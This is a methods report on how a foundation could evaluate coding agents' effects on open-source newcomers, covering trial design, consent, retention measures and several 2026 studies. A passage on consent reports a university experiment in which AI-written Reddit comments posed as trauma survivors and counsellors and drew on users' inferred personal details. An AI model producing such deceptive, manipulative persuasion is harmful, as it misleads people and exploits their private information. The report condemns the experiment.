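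Passing that check can still give false confidence. *Investigating Impacts of Health Policies Using Staggered Difference-in-Differences* (2023) examined whether an online consultation system changed how many antibiotics doctors prescribed. In the year before late adopters got the system, their prescribing did not differ significantly from the trend in the comparison group (the estimated gap was 0.4 items per 1,000 patients a month, with a 95% interval from −0.3 to 1.1). But if that gap had kept growing in a straight line, the system's apparent effect would no longer have been significant at any point. Finding no significant difference beforehand does not prove there was none, and the same is true of finding no significant change afterwards. Evaluators should work out how large a difference in trends would overturn their result and whether a difference that large is plausible.

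### When projects adopt at different times

Few projects adopt an agent in the same month, so evaluators can compare a project that adopted in April with one that will not adopt until July. But older statistical methods also use the April project as a comparison for the July one, even though the agent is already affecting the April project. This distorts the result if the agent's effect changes over time. Newer methods avoid the problem by using only data from projects and months without an agent to predict what would have happened in each project had it not adopted one.

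Evaluators also have to assume that a project does not change in anticipation of the agent. In the formal version given in *Difference-in-Differences Meets Synthetic Control* (2025), each project's outcome before adoption equals what it would have been if the project had never adopted the agent. Maintainers who clear their backlog the month before switching the agent on would violate this assumption.

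Agarwal, He and Vasilescu (2026) used this design in *AI IDEs or Autonomous Agents?* to study coding agents in open-source projects. They dated each project's adoption to the first month with a pull request from a recognisable agent, and followed projects until November 2025. They divided the adopters into 401 projects with no sign of an earlier AI code editor and 117 that had used one.

For each adopter, they looked for similar projects that had not adopted an agent. A model estimated every project's chance of adopting from its age and recent activity, including the previous six months, and they matched adopters to projects with similar chances and the same main programming language. This produced 606 comparison projects for the larger group but only 73 for the smaller one. The average effects after adoption were:

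| Outcome | No earlier AI editor | Earlier AI editor |
|---|---|---|
| Commits | +36% | +3% (not significant) |
| Lines of code added | +77% | −6% (not significant) |
| Warnings from code-checking software | +18% | +19% (not significant) |
| Code complexity | +35% | +43% |

Agarwal and colleagues conclude that agents bring large gains in speed only where they are a project's first AI tool, while the code becomes harder to maintain whether or not the project used AI before. But few of the projects had already used an AI editor, and the 95% interval for the change in their commits runs from about −14% to +23%, so a useful gain is still possible. These projects also typically had 423 stars, compared with 68 for the others, so community size may explain some of the apparent effect of earlier AI use.

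The rise in complexity is also uncertain. In projects that had already used an AI editor, complexity was significantly higher than expected two months before the agent's first visible pull request. It may have been rising anyway, or people may have been using an agent that left no trace. Agarwal and colleagues call this concerning, though they do not consider it a clear violation of parallel trends.

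The study also included only adopters with at least ten pull requests by agents, which leaves out any project that tried an agent, disliked it and stopped after three. It measured speed and code quality, so it does not show whether newcomers stayed. Evaluators could use the same design with retention as the outcome, but they would have to include projects that stopped using agents.

### Growing projects and struggling ones

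Projects that adopt an agent may already have been changing differently from those that don't, which can make the agent look better or worse than it is. If growing projects adopt agents to keep up with demand, the agent will seem to attract newcomers who were coming anyway. If projects adopt agents because they are losing maintainers, the agent will seem to drive people away. A project may also adopt an agent when its review queue is at its longest. Such queues often shrink anyway, so the agent can look helpful even if it does nothing.

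Matching projects on their history can account for some of the differences between adopters and non-adopters. He, Miller and colleagues (2025), in *Speed at the Cost of Quality*, expected that projects adopting Cursor, an AI code editor with an agent, might already be busier and growing faster than others, so they compared 806 adopters with 1,380 projects that had followed similar paths over the previous six months. But they could match projects only on public data. For example, a maintainer might adopt an agent because she is about to start a new job, which could affect the project's future but would not appear in its history.

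### Randomised rollout

Randomly choosing which projects get the new permission balances growing and struggling projects across the two groups, including projects whose troubles nobody has noticed yet. Evaluators then don't need to assume parallel trends, but they still have to assume that people follow the assignment, that few drop out because of it, and that what happens in one group does not affect the other.

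The trial of Wikipedia's Teahouse help forum shows how much a random comparison group can add. A program called HostBot invites promising new editors to the forum. Earlier research compared invited editors who visited with those who did not. People who accept the invitation are probably more motivated to begin with, so that comparison could not show whether the forum helped.

Meta-Wiki's *Teahouse long term new editor retention* (2015) describes a better test. The researchers selected new editors on 71 days between October 2014 and January 2015. Each had registered within the past 48 hours, made at least five edits, and received no block or serious warning. Each day, the researchers randomly chose 50 people who would get no invitation. After further checks, they had 11,674 invited editors and 3,092 in the comparison group. The invited group included everyone who received an invitation, whether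 or not they visited the Teahouse.

They then checked who had made at least one edit, and who had made at least five, in three later periods, which gave six tests. Two were significant. Invited editors were more likely to have made at least one edit three to four weeks after registering (p = 0.048), and at least five edits between two and six months after registering (p = 0.031). In both cases, they were over 10% more likely than the comparison group to still be editing. The other four results pointed the same way but could have been due to chance.

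This evidence is weaker than it first appears. If invitations did nothing and the six tests were independent, there would be about a 26% chance of at least one significant result. A common correction would require a p-value below 0.0083, and neither result is close to that. The effect is also surprisingly large, given that only about 2% of the invited editors visited the Teahouse, according to Wikimedia Phabricator's *Teahouse retention analysis*, the project's working notes. If 10 of every 100 uninvited editors stayed, a 10% increase would mean one extra editor per 100 invitations, but only about two of those 100 visited. Either the Teahouse persuaded half of its visitors to stay, or the invitation itself encouraged people to stay.

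*Evaluating the Impact of the Wikipedia Teahouse on newcomer socialization and retention* (Morgan and Halfaker, 2018) reports better newcomer retention in both the short and long term. Later trials of other ways to welcome newcomers give reason for caution. *Welcome messages fail to improve newbie retention* (Bayer, 2021) describes one in which Cornell University researchers sent automated welcome messages to new accounts on French Wikipedia. The trial included 57,084 accounts and found no significant effect on retention. The researchers, who had published their analysis plan beforehand, suggest that the Teahouse result may be a false positive.

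*Increasing Participation in Peer Production Communities with the Newcomer Homepage* (Warncke-Wang, Ho and colleagues, 2023) reports an even larger trial, with 244,060 accounts on 27 Wikipedias. A page that suggested easy tasks and offered help slightly increased the share of newcomers who made a first edit, but had no detectable effect on whether they returned. *Adventures in onboarding new users on Wikipedia*, by the Community Data Science Collective, describes an earlier trial of a game-like tutorial. Users loved the tutorial but did not contribute more afterwards, so a satisfaction survey alone would have made it look like a success.

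In experiments on four Wikipedias, newcomers who received a single "thanks" for their work were 2 percentage points more likely to stay, according to Nieman Lab. On Arabic Wikipedia, retention rose from 11% to 13%. But plausible ideas for keeping newcomers have often had no measurable effect, so a foundation should not assume that a friendly agent will improve retention.

A foundation that plans to give every project the permission eventually can still randomise the order. Athey and Imbens (2018) show in *Design-based Analysis in Difference-In-Differences Settings with Staggered Adoption* that when adoption dates are random, standard difference-in-differences gives an unbiased estimate of a weighted average of the effects. However, the waves must be far enough apart for newcomers' follow-up to end before their project switches. A newcomer who arrives in May and whose project switches in July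 will spend most of a six-month follow-up under the new rule. With waves a year apart, evaluators can compare people who arrived in the first half of each year, because their follow-up ends before the next switch.

### Why whole projects should get the same rule

The Teahouse researchers could randomise individuals because inviting one newcomer has little effect on others. But an agent in an open-source project affects everyone there. If it replied to only half of the newcomers, maintainers would have more time for the other half, and everyone could read its answers. If it could work on only half of the beginner issues, more newcomers would work on the rest. These are examples of interference, in which the agent's presence in one group changes outcomes in the comparison group. Evaluators can reduce interference by randomising places instead of people. Hinnosaar et al. (2019) did this on Wikipedia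 in *Externalities in Knowledge Production*, adding content to some pages and leaving similar pages unchanged.

Assigning whole projects to groups still does not stop people from moving between projects. Suppose each of the foundation's two groups would normally attract 600 newcomers. In projects with the new permission, the agent takes so many easy issues that 30 newcomers go to projects in the other group instead. The groups then have 570 and 630 newcomers, a gap of 60, although only 30 people moved and the foundation lost nobody.

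Interference can also hide harm. A maintainer might review pull requests for two projects, one in the group with the agent and one in the group without it. If the agent opens so many pull requests in the first project that she falls behind in both, newcomers to both projects wait longer, and the comparison between the groups shows no difference.

The foundation should therefore look up which projects shared maintainers or many contributors over the previous year, and assign each connected cluster to a single group. It should also count how many newcomers move between groups during the trial. Clustering leaves fewer independent units to compare, so the trial will need more data. It is usually still worthwhile, because when groups affect each other, collecting more data makes the estimate more precise without removing its bias.

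### Early enthusiasm and changing models

An agent's effects in the first month don't reliably predict its effects in the sixth. He et al. found that projects adopting Cursor added three to five times as many lines of code in the first month, but the gain disappeared after two months. They attribute much of the slowdown to more complex code and more warnings from code-checking software. Fading enthusiasm would produce a similar pattern and is hard to rule out, because a configuration file shows when a project adopted the tool but not how much people still use it. In the Carnegie Mellon study, projects that had used an AI editor before adopting an agent also had a brief rise in commits, but by the sixth month their estimated commits were about 35% below what the model predicted without the agent.

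An agent's social effects may worsen over time. Maintainers are likely to read everything a new agent posts for the first few weeks and then pay less attention, so harm to newcomers could appear then. Evaluators should report results for each month since the switch as well as the overall average, and a good average should not outweigh a steady decline at the end.

The agent may also change during the study. Cursor released its agent features in November 2024 and made them the default in February 2025, in the middle of the period He and colleagues studied. They repeated the analysis for projects that adopted Cursor before and after these changes, and their main results held. In the foundation's trial, both groups use the same agent, so the comparison stays fair if an update reaches both on the same day. But the result is an average over two versions, and the newer one may have had only a few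 weeks of testing. If possible, the foundation should keep one version throughout. Otherwise it should update both groups at once and report the results for each version separately. In a before-and-after comparison, an update on the day of the switch would make it impossible to separate the effect of the update from the effect of the switch.

### When people avoid one of the groups

Randomisation makes a comparison fair only among those who agree to take part. METR (2026) faced this problem when measuring how AI affects experienced open-source developers' speed. In its first study, from early 2025, developers listed the tasks they planned to do, and METR randomly chose whether they could use AI for each one. Tasks took 19% longer with AI (confidence interval 2% to 39%).

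METR began a second study in August 2025, with ten of the original developers and 47 new ones, who worked on more than 800 tasks. This time, tasks with AI took 18% less time for the returning developers and 4% less for the new ones. Both confidence intervals included zero, and METR considers the results unreliable because some developers and tasks were missing from the sample.

Many developers no longer wanted to do half of their work without AI. Some refused to join, and METR had also cut the pay from $150 to $50 an hour, which probably made refusal more common. Among those who did join, 30% to 50% said they held back some tasks because they did not want to do them without AI. One said he avoided submitting issues that would take two hours with AI and 20 hours without it. Some were also less likely to finish tasks without AI, and one finished none of those tasks.

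The random assignment worked, but it applied only to tasks people were willing to do with or without AI, and AI probably helped least with those. METR therefore thinks the true speed-up was larger than its estimate. Among other options, it is considering assigning each developer to either always or never use AI. That would stop people from choosing which tasks to submit, but even more of them might refuse to join because they could end up with no AI at all.

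In a trial of harm, the same kind of selection could make an agent look safer than it is. Overwhelmed maintainers may refuse to take part because they fear more pull requests, which leaves the projects that can best cope with them. The foundation's design avoids part of METR's problem because both groups keep the agent. The foundation can reduce the rest by having projects agree before the draw to accept either group, and by promising those that have to wait that they will get the permission later if the trial goes well. It should publish how many projects declined, why, and their retention before the trial.

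### Consent as part of the design

Researchers sometimes avoid these refusals by not asking. Two well-known cases show what this can cost a community.

In 2020, Qiushi Wu and Kangjie Lu of the University of Minnesota tested whether someone could slip security flaws into the Linux kernel, the core of the operating system. They sent its maintainers a few patches under false names. The patches appeared to fix small problems but introduced new flaws. Wu and Lu planned to warn the maintainers before anyone merged the patches. The university's ethics board decided that the work was not research on human subjects. Wu and Lu described the experiment in a 2021 paper on what they called "hypocrite commits".

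In April 2021, another member of the research group sent patches that seemed pointless, and the maintainers suspected a further experiment. Greg Kroah-Hartman, one of the kernel's senior maintainers, wrote that the community "does not appreciate being experimented on" and barred contributions from the university. Volunteers then rechecked more than 400 of the university's earlier patches, most of which were fine. The researchers apologised and withdrew the paper. They said they had not asked permission because the maintainers would then have looked for the flawed patches.

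Researchers at the University of Zurich gave a similar reason for an experiment on Reddit. Between November 2024 and March 2025, they used AI to write more than 1,700 comments in r/changemyview, a forum where people post an opinion and invite others to change their mind. The forum prohibited undisclosed AI comments. Some accounts posed as people with relevant experience, including a rape survivor and a trauma counsellor. Some comments used personal details that another AI model had inferred from a user's posting history. A draft paper reported that the comments were three to six times as persuasive as the human baseline.

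The researchers told the moderators only afterwards, and the moderators told the forum's members in April 2025, many of whom were furious. The moderators filed an ethics complaint, Reddit banned the accounts and threatened legal action, and the university issued a warning to the lead researcher. The team decided not to publish.

The argument that secrecy makes a trial more realistic has some merit in both cases. A maintainer who expects sabotage reads more carefully, and people who know they are arguing with a machine may respond differently. But a secret trial can damage what a community evaluation is supposed to measure. Once members learn that a sympathetic stranger was part of an experiment, they have reason to suspect the next one, who may be a real newcomer.

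Secrecy would also gain the foundation little, because it wants to know what happens when people work alongside a labelled agent, and hiding the label would make the trial less realistic. The drawback of openness is that maintainers who know evaluators are watching may supervise the agent more closely or treat beginners more kindly than usual. If both groups behave better, part of this effect cancels out in the comparison, but closer supervision of the agent could still hide harm that would appear after the trial. A longer trial helps because few people stay on their best behaviour for six months.

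Communities can also consent to a test without knowing every detail of it. The Teahouse's researchers planned to try a new machine-learning system for choosing which newcomers to invite. According to Wikimedia Phabricator, they meant to ask for the community's agreement first, then hide from the hosts which system had chosen each newcomer. Kernel maintainers could agree to receive some flawed patches over the next year, with a trusted colleague ready to stop any that got too far. They might be a little more careful for a while, but they would know they were taking part.

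Wikipedia offers working examples of group consent. HostBot's operators publicly requested approval and proposed a two-week trial, with Teahouse hosts checking the bot every day (*Bots/Requests for approval/HostBot 2*). For the newcomer homepage experiment, each of the 27 communities decided through its usual discussion process whether to join. Warncke-Wang and colleagues published their plans and watched for signs of trouble during the first two weeks. They did not tell individual newcomers about the experiment, but anyone could switch the new features on or off.

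That approach also had drawbacks. The team designed the homepage with small and medium-sized Wikipedias partly because some larger communities had come to resist live experiments. English Wikipedia, for example, has a page titled "Wikipedia is not a laboratory". The findings may not apply to communities like those. The team also excluded anyone who changed the setting by hand, which can bias a trial if people switch a feature off because they dislike it.

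The foundation can go further on consent and still keep its comparison fair. Each project should vote on whether to join, and a notice where newcomers open their first pull request should explain the trial, the agent and the data that evaluators will collect. Newcomers should be able to decline replies from the agent and still count in their project's group. The evaluators should delete anyone's data on request and report how many people in each group asked. A much higher number in the projects with the new permission would itself be a sign of trouble.

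## Measuring newcomer arrival and retention

The foundation plans to compare the share of newcomers in each group who contribute again within six months. Two careful analysts could get different figures from the same records, because one might start the six months when a newcomer opens a pull request and the other when a maintainer merges it. So the foundation has to settle its definitions before the trial starts.

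### Definitions for the trial

| Measure | A definition the foundation could use |
|---|---|
| Arrival | A person opens their first pull request to a project, whether or not maintainers accept it |
| First acceptance | A maintainer merges one of that person's pull requests within 90 days of arrival |
| Second contribution | The person opens another pull request that does not replace or continue the first |
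| Six-month retention | The share of arrivals who make a second contribution within 180 days of arriving |

Arrivals matter as much as retention. Suppose 600 newcomers arrive in the group of projects that keeps the approval step and 540 arrive in the group with the new permission. If 20% return in both groups, the first keeps 120 people and the second keeps 108, even though their retention rates are the same.

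Arrivals also matter for a statistical reason. The foundation randomises projects, but newcomers choose whether to turn up. If the agent discourages hesitant beginners from opening a pull request, the newcomers in the two groups will differ, and the difference in retention will mix the agent's effect on whether newcomers stay with its effect on who arrives. The number of retained newcomers per project avoids this problem because it covers every randomised project, so the foundation should report it beside the retention rate.

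Pull requests are the easiest contributions to count, but some projects no longer take them from strangers. *Open Source Stewardship Communities* (2026) describes controls that GitHub introduced in 2026, partly in response to AI-assisted pull requests. A project can now disable pull requests or accept them only from collaborators. Some projects that turn away outside code still want bug reports, documentation and discussion, but under the definition above, their arrivals would drop to zero whatever the agent did. Evaluators should record the date of any such change and keep a second count that includes issues and comments.

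Other studies count only people whose work a project accepted. *Adoption and Ecosystem Health* (2026), a study of multi-agent AI frameworks, defines a contributor as someone with at least one merged pull request or commit. Under this definition, a project's retention rate would probably rise if it began rejecting the work of its weakest beginners.

The choice of starting date can also hide harm. Suppose a project counts newcomers as retained if they open a second pull request within six months. A newcomer opens a first pull request on 1 March, sees it merged on 1 May and opens another on 1 October. The second pull request came seven months after the first but five months after the merge, so this person counts as retained only if the six months start at the merge. If an agent slows down review, counting from the merge gives newcomers in the agent's group extra time to return.

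Without the rule about pull requests that replace or continue the first one, many beginners would count as "returning" contributors within an hour if an agent told them to split one large change into three.

Evaluators should search each project's whole history to identify newcomers, because if the records begin in January 2023, a veteran who was last active in 2021 looks like a newcomer. Evaluators should also merge accounts that belong to the same person. Ouf and Guizani (2026), in *Same Project, Different Start*, did this by matching usernames with email addresses, which affected 2.5% of their records.

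Finally, evaluators should separate volunteers from people paid to contribute. *Adoption and Ecosystem Health* reports that 69% of early contributors to Microsoft's Agent Framework had returned by day 150, but more than half of them were affiliated with Microsoft. *Characterizing the Roles of Contributors in Open-source Scientific Software Projects* (2020) found that staff stayed with a project for a median of about four years and undergraduates for four months, while outside contributors typically stayed for one day. If a university assigned two more employees to a project during the trial, they could easily outweigh any effect the agent had on volunteers in the retention figures.

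### How long a silence counts as leaving

Measuring how long people stay requires a rule for deciding when someone has left, but the foundation's outcome measures only whether they came back within 180 days, so it doesn't need one.

Ouf and Guizani treat a contributor as gone after more than five months without recorded activity. They compared 2,001 newcomers who joined projects through events such as Google Summer of Code with 2,001 who joined the same projects on their own. The event newcomers stayed for a median of 8.2 months and the others for 4.8. Both medians would be much lower if the study covered all newcomers, because it includes only people with at least three commits, and about half of contributors contribute just once. The study also matched the two groups on the number of commits each person made, which depends partly on how long they stayed.

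The same study shows how much retention figures depend on which newcomers are counted. Newcomers from mentoring programmes stayed for a median of 5.9 months, against 9.8 months for those from events without mentors. The 5.9 months covers everyone who was mentored, but the 9.8 months covers only people who carried on after their event had ended, so the gap alone doesn't show that mentoring backfires. Ouf and Guizani acknowledge that this difference in coverage explains part of the gap, though they also suspect that some people depend on their mentors and drift away without them.

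A five-month rule would misclassify some people, such as a student who contributes every summer and would be counted as leaving each winter. *Will You Come Back to Contribute?* (2021) instead identifies breaks by comparing each developer's pauses with their own usual pattern of activity. In 18 organisations, every core developer took at least one break, and about 45% disengaged completely for a year or more. This method works for established members but not for a newcomer with one contribution, who has no usual pattern to compare with.

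No single cut-off is right, so evaluators should choose one in advance and check whether the result holds with others. *Building Digital Societies as Ecosystems* (2026) repeats its analysis of whole communities with several thresholds for inactivity, from no activity to 10% of a community's yearly average, and with versions that require two or three quiet years in a row. The foundation could do the same for individuals, using gaps of three, five and nine months.

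Readers should also check how a paper defines its "retention curve". In *Adoption and Ecosystem Health*, the curve shows the share of people who have returned by a given day, so it tends to rise over time. Ouf and Guizani's curve shows the share who have not yet left, so it can only fall. The two curves would give different values for the same project at six months, even if both were correct.

### Survival analysis

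Six-month retention is a simple percentage once every newcomer has had six months to return. Before then, some have joined too recently to be counted as retained or lost. Survival analysis, which medical researchers use to estimate how long patients live, can include these incomplete records. *An Empirical Comparison of Developer Retention* (2017) applies it to developers in the communities around RubyGems and npm, the package registries for Ruby and JavaScript.

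Suppose a project has 100 newcomers, and 50 leave in their first month. Another 10 stay through that month, but they joined so recently that the data end there. The project can follow the other 40 into the second month, when 8 of them leave.

| Month | People followed | Left | Share who stayed | Estimated survival so far |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 100 | 50 | 50% | 50% |
| 2 | 40 | 8 | 80% | 0.5 × 0.8 = 40% |

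Counting only the 32 people known to be active after two months gives a retention rate of 32%, which is too low because it treats the 10 recent newcomers as if they had all left. Counting all 10 as still active gives 42%, which is too high. The survival estimate assumes that they would have stayed at the same rate as the other 40, of whom 32 remained. By that rate, 8 of the 10 would have remained, which brings the total to 40 people, or 40%.

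This is the Kaplan–Meier estimate. In general, if *n* people are under observation at the start of a period and *d* of them leave during it, the share who stay is 1 − *d*/*n*. The estimate is the product of these shares over all the periods so far. The median stay is the time it takes the estimate to fall to one half, which is one month in this example.

The method can also estimate the foundation's outcome by treating returning, rather than leaving, as the event. Suppose that of 100 newcomers, 10 return within three months and 40 of the rest joined too recently to follow any longer. Of the remaining 50, 5 return in the next three months. The estimated share who have not returned by six months is 0.9 × 0.9 = 81%, so estimated six-month retention is 19%. Dividing the 15 observed returns by all 100 newcomers would give only 15%.

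These estimates are reliable only if recent newcomers behave like earlier ones, and in open source they often don't. Every October, the Hacktoberfest event attracts people who want to make a few quick contributions. Ouf and Guizani found that 61% of newcomers from events like this showed a burst of activity that soon faded. If the data end in December, these newcomers' records are incomplete, and the estimate would be based on the assumption that they stay as long as the spring's newcomers. The same problem arises if the agent's behaviour changed recently.

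Counting people as having left only after a set period of silence also misses departures near the end of the data. Under a five-month rule, someone who went quiet three months ago has not yet "left", so survival looks too high. Evaluators can fix this by ending the analysis five months before the data end and using the remaining months only to check who came back.

Survival studies often compare groups with a hazard ratio, which divides the leaving rate among people still present in one group by the same rate in the other. Ouf and Guizani report a ratio of 0.62 for event newcomers and describe them as 38% less likely to have left at any point. This is slightly inaccurate, because the ratio means that those still active leave at a 38% lower rate. When half of the comparison group has left, the ratio implies that 35% of the event group has left, which is 30% fewer. The foundation set its margin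 in percentage points, so it should convert any hazard ratio into the percentage-point difference at six months before comparing it with the margin.

The safest plan is to stop adding newcomers to the analysis six months before the trial ends, so that everyone in it has a complete record. The foundation then needs survival curves only for interim checks and to see when people leave.

### Two studies of agents and newcomers

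Two studies published in mid-2026 used difference-in-differences to estimate how human participation changes after projects adopt coding agents, and their results seem to conflict. *Augmentation with Dilution* (Zhang, Jiang and Koziolek, 2026) covers 11,097 GitHub repositories from January 2023 to May 2026. *Decoupling Code Complexity from Newcomer Participation* (Xu, Cui and colleagues, 2026) uses agents' configuration files on GitHub to identify 1,888 projects that had adopted an agent. Its main analysis compares the 603 that had a genuine period before adoption with similar projects that had not adopted an agent.

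| | Zhang and colleagues | Xu and colleagues |
|---|---|---|
| Number of people | No significant change in human contributors (+0.014, p = 0.224) | No significant fall in arriving newcomers |
| Other results for newcomers | Their share of participation falls by 3.7 percentage points (p < 0.001) | Onboarding and retention unchanged |
| Effect on the work | Review depth rises by 5.3% | Code becomes somewhat more complex |
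| Conclusion | Agents add to human work and dilute people's share of it | Agents do not crowd out newcomers |

Xu and colleagues tested the fear that agents take the simple tasks beginners start with and make the code harder to read. The code did become harder to read, with complexity per function rising by about 11% on one measure for Python code and by 3% to 4% on another measure across all languages. But newcomer participation did not fall in the groups of projects where complexity had risen. The number of issues labelled for beginners did not fall either, though Xu and colleagues warn that this measure is sparse and that they could not check it for parallel trends.

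Neither team found fewer people. The apparent conflict is between a falling share and a steady count, and a share can fall without anyone leaving. Here are three invented ways for newcomers' share of a project's pull requests to drop from 20% to 16%:

| | Newcomers' pull requests | Other people's | Agent's | Newcomers' share of all | Newcomers' share among people |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Before | 20 | 80 | 0 | 20% | 20% |
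| The agent adds 25 | 20 | 80 | 25 | 16% | 20% |
| Regulars add 25 | 20 | 105 | 0 | 16% | 16% |
| Regulars replace newcomers | 16 | 84 | 0 | 16% | 16% |

Newcomers' work declines only in the last row. In the second row, the agent's extra work alone produces a 4-point fall, slightly more than Zhang and colleagues found. Leaving agents out of the denominator would reveal the cause of that fall, but only a count of newcomers' pull requests would distinguish the last two rows.

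Regular contributors can open many more pull requests. *Engineering Signals of Human-AI Collaboration in the Agentic Coding Era* (2026) analysed all 33,228 merged pull requests in vLLM and SGLang, two fast-growing AI infrastructure projects. Output and the number of participants both rose substantially as AI tools spread, and people, many presumably with AI help, accounted for most of the increase.

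### Does dilution explain the difference?

Dilution is the most likely explanation, and the timing supports it. Zhang and colleagues found that newcomers' share fell immediately after adoption and then stayed level. An agent adds pull requests from its first day, so dilution would lower the share right away. If newcomers were giving up because the code had become harder to understand, the share would probably fall over months.

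How to interpret the 3.7-point fall in newcomers' share of participation depends on what the total includes. If it includes agents' pull requests, the share could have fallen without any loss of newcomers. If it includes only people, and the number of people held steady, agents' work cannot have diluted the share, so either regulars became more active or newcomers became scarcer. Zhang and colleagues attribute the broader fall in human participation to accumulating AI-generated pull requests, which fits the first interpretation.

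"Human contributor density" fell by 0.019, about half as much as newcomers' share, which fits pure dilution less well. Dilution alone should reduce the share of all human contributors by at least as much as it reduces newcomers' share, because newcomers are part of that group. If both figures are shares of the same total, experienced contributors' share must have risen by about 1.8 points while newcomers' share fell by 3.7. If density means something else, such as the number of people per pull request, the two declines are not comparable and don't count against dilution.

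The number of newcomers could have fallen even though the total number of human contributors held steady. The p-value implies a 95% interval of roughly −0.009 to +0.037. If the estimate is on a logarithmic scale, as is common for counts, this interval excludes a drop of more than about 1% in the total. But if newcomers make up a fifth of contributors, a 5% drop in newcomers would lower the total by only 1%. An increase in the number of active regulars could also offset the loss entirely.

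Xu and colleagues measured newcomers directly, which is better evidence on this point. Their estimates ranged from a small increase to a slight decrease under the most cautious assumptions about trends, and the lower end of the interval matters more than the lack of significance. If projects in both studies were equally variable and Xu and colleagues had one comparison project for each of the 603 adopters, a rough calculation suggests that their smaller sample would make the interval about three times as wide as Zhang and colleagues'. That is around 7% either way for a count of all contributors, and more for newcomers, who are fewer and so vary more from month to month, so the study could easily miss a 5% loss of newcomers.

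The two samples may also contain different kinds of adopter. *A Few Pages of Markdown* (2026) re-examined 509 of the projects in which Agarwal and colleagues had detected agents through their pull requests, and found that 236 of them (46%) had no AI configuration files. The projects with such files had far more stars and were more active. A search for configuration files, like the one by Xu and colleagues, would therefore miss almost half of these adopters and favour popular projects, which may attract newcomers whatever their agents do.

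Requiring projects to have some history before adoption narrows the sample further. This requirement removed 1,285 of the 1,888 adopters that Xu and colleagues found, leaving established projects. For an agent called OpenHands, Khosravani and Mockus had only four projects with enough earlier history to plot. Zhang and colleagues report that the effects of adoption vary with a project's size, language and maturity, so a finding from established projects may not apply to young ones. *From Conversation to Contribution* (2026), a before-and-after study, found that more people took part after adoption in its main group of projects but not consistently in its other groups. It concludes that the increase may reflect which projects the main group contained.

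Hidden use of AI probably makes real effects look smaller. *Adoption and Impact of Command-Line AI Coding Agents* (2026), a study of developers at Microsoft, points out that in research on public repositories, a "non-adopter" is only someone who left no visible sign of using an agent. Suppose agents reduce newcomer arrivals by 6%, and a third of the comparison projects use them undetected. Arrivals across the comparison group then fall by 2% on average, so the estimated effect is 4%. This could help explain why Xu and colleagues found no decline, but it could not have created the fall in share that Zhang and colleagues found.

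Both studies would also miss harm that reaches every project. Poor contributions from strangers' agents, for example, arrive whether or not a project has adopted an agent itself, and they could have caused the drop in beginner labels that Hoshikawa and colleagues found. If adopters and non-adopters lose newcomers at the same rate, difference-in-differences shows no effect.

The evidence is moderately reassuring about a project's own agent, but we can conclude little from it about agents in general. To settle the general question, someone would have to recompute newcomers per project per month in both samples, using the same definition of a newcomer and the same method of detecting agents. The foundation can avoid this ambiguity in its own trial by publishing counts alongside every share.

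### People who never appear

These counts miss any newcomer who asks an AI assistant for help, gets an answer and moves on. Mara Averick's essay *What We're No Longer Seeing* is about this problem. She wrote it for stdlib, an open-source project that provides mathematical tools for JavaScript. The essay draws on more than a hundred interviews that the stdlib team held with people in and around its community.

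Averick argues that getting stuck used to be useful because people asked for help in an issue or a forum, where they and the community became aware of each other. When an assistant answers privately, the person makes progress but meets nobody, and may think of the project only as software they depend on. Averick distinguishes these users from lurkers, who at least read the forum and could see how it worked. She worries that members no longer know whom to invite, though she does not claim that every unseen user is a lost contributor.

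The best evidence that public questions have declined comes from Stack Overflow, a site where programmers answer each other's questions. According to the essay, del Rio-Chanona and colleagues compared its activity after the release of ChatGPT with activity on similar Russian and Chinese sites, where ChatGPT was unavailable, and on mathematics forums, where it was less useful. Within six months, activity on Stack Overflow fell by 25% relative to the other sites, which the researchers consider a lower bound. Experienced users and beginners both posted less, so the missing questions did not all come from potential newcomers.

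Open-source communities have noticed similar declines. In *The AI Shockwave in Open Source Communities*, a talk at the 2026 FOSDEM conference, Wagner and Allen describe one in the community around Grafana Labs, the monitoring software company where they work. They had come to expect growth of 8% to 18% a quarter, but in one quarter the number of people entering the community fell by 27%. Visits to the company's website from search engines were down by about 30%, which they attributed largely to people asking chatbots instead. Experienced members stayed as active as before.

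The Grafana evidence comes from one bad quarter at one company, with nothing to compare it with. An audience member suggested that changes to Grafana's products might have driven people away, and the speakers had no breakdown of why people leave. The Stack Overflow result rests on a much stronger comparison, but it measures the number of public questions, and it is still unknown whether fewer questions lead to fewer contributors.

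Another person at the talk asked whether AI could let people skip the questions, fix a problem themselves and first meet the community through a pull request. Wagner agreed that people could move through the early stages faster. In that case, public questions would fall while first pull requests held steady or rose. Xu and colleagues found steady arrivals, but that isn't evidence either way, because people can ask a chatbot about any project, including those in the comparison group.

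### What surveys and web traffic can add

Project records cannot show who stayed away, but a survey can reach users who have never posted anything. *Perspective on AI and quantum open-source software* shows how much the two sources can differ. In a survey of the quantum software community, 715 of the 917 people who answered the question said they used AI for quantum tasks. In the median quantum project, only 0.43% of pull requests in 2026 disclosed any AI use. The figures measure different things, since most AI use never leads to a pull request and so does not appear in project records.

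The foundation could ask users four short questions:

- When did you last get stuck using this software?
- Where did you look for help first?
- Did you know that the project welcomes contributions?
- Have you considered making one, and what stopped you?

The answers will depend on where the foundation asks its questions. A link in the project's chat room reaches people who have already found the community. A notice in the documentation or release notes reaches more outsiders, though someone who uses the software entirely through an assistant may see neither. Courses and conferences are worth trying because they may reach such users. The foundation should ask the same questions in the same places before and during the trial, because changes in the answers are more reliable than the answers at any one time.

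Wagner and Allen survey current members because people who have left a community are hard to reach. To hear from those who leave, the foundation could ask each newcomer for permission to contact them later, then write to them after 30 days whether or not they are still active.

Documentation traffic can show whether people are still interested in contributing, especially traffic to the contributing guide and build instructions, which ordinary users have little reason to open. Evaluators should exclude known crawlers and remember that an AI assistant may read a page on someone's behalf or answer from memory without visiting it. Package downloads are a poor measure of how many users there are, since automated testing systems download the same package repeatedly. On forums, the number of people asking their first question each month is a better measure than the total number of questions, which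 one person can inflate by asking many.

These signals are more informative together:

| Visits to the contributing guide | People asking a first question | First pull requests | Possible explanation |
|---|---|---|---|
| Steady | Fewer | Steady | People get help privately and still contribute |
| Steady | Fewer | Fewer | People consider contributing, but something stops them |
| Steady | Steady | Fewer | Beginner tasks are scarce, or the project has restricted pull requests |
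| Fewer | Fewer | Fewer | Interest has fallen, or people know the project only through an assistant |

Private assistants should affect both of the foundation's groups about equally, so they are unlikely to bias the comparison, although they may leave fewer newcomers to compare. But where the foundation's own agent replies without approval, people get public answers within seconds, and some who would have asked a chatbot may ask in the project instead, where maintainers can see them. Maintainers could use the agent's log to find everyone who asked it a question but never opened a pull request, and invite some of them personally, as Averick recommends. If they do, they should do it in both groups, or the trial will also measure the effect of the invitations.

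## Measuring reviewer load

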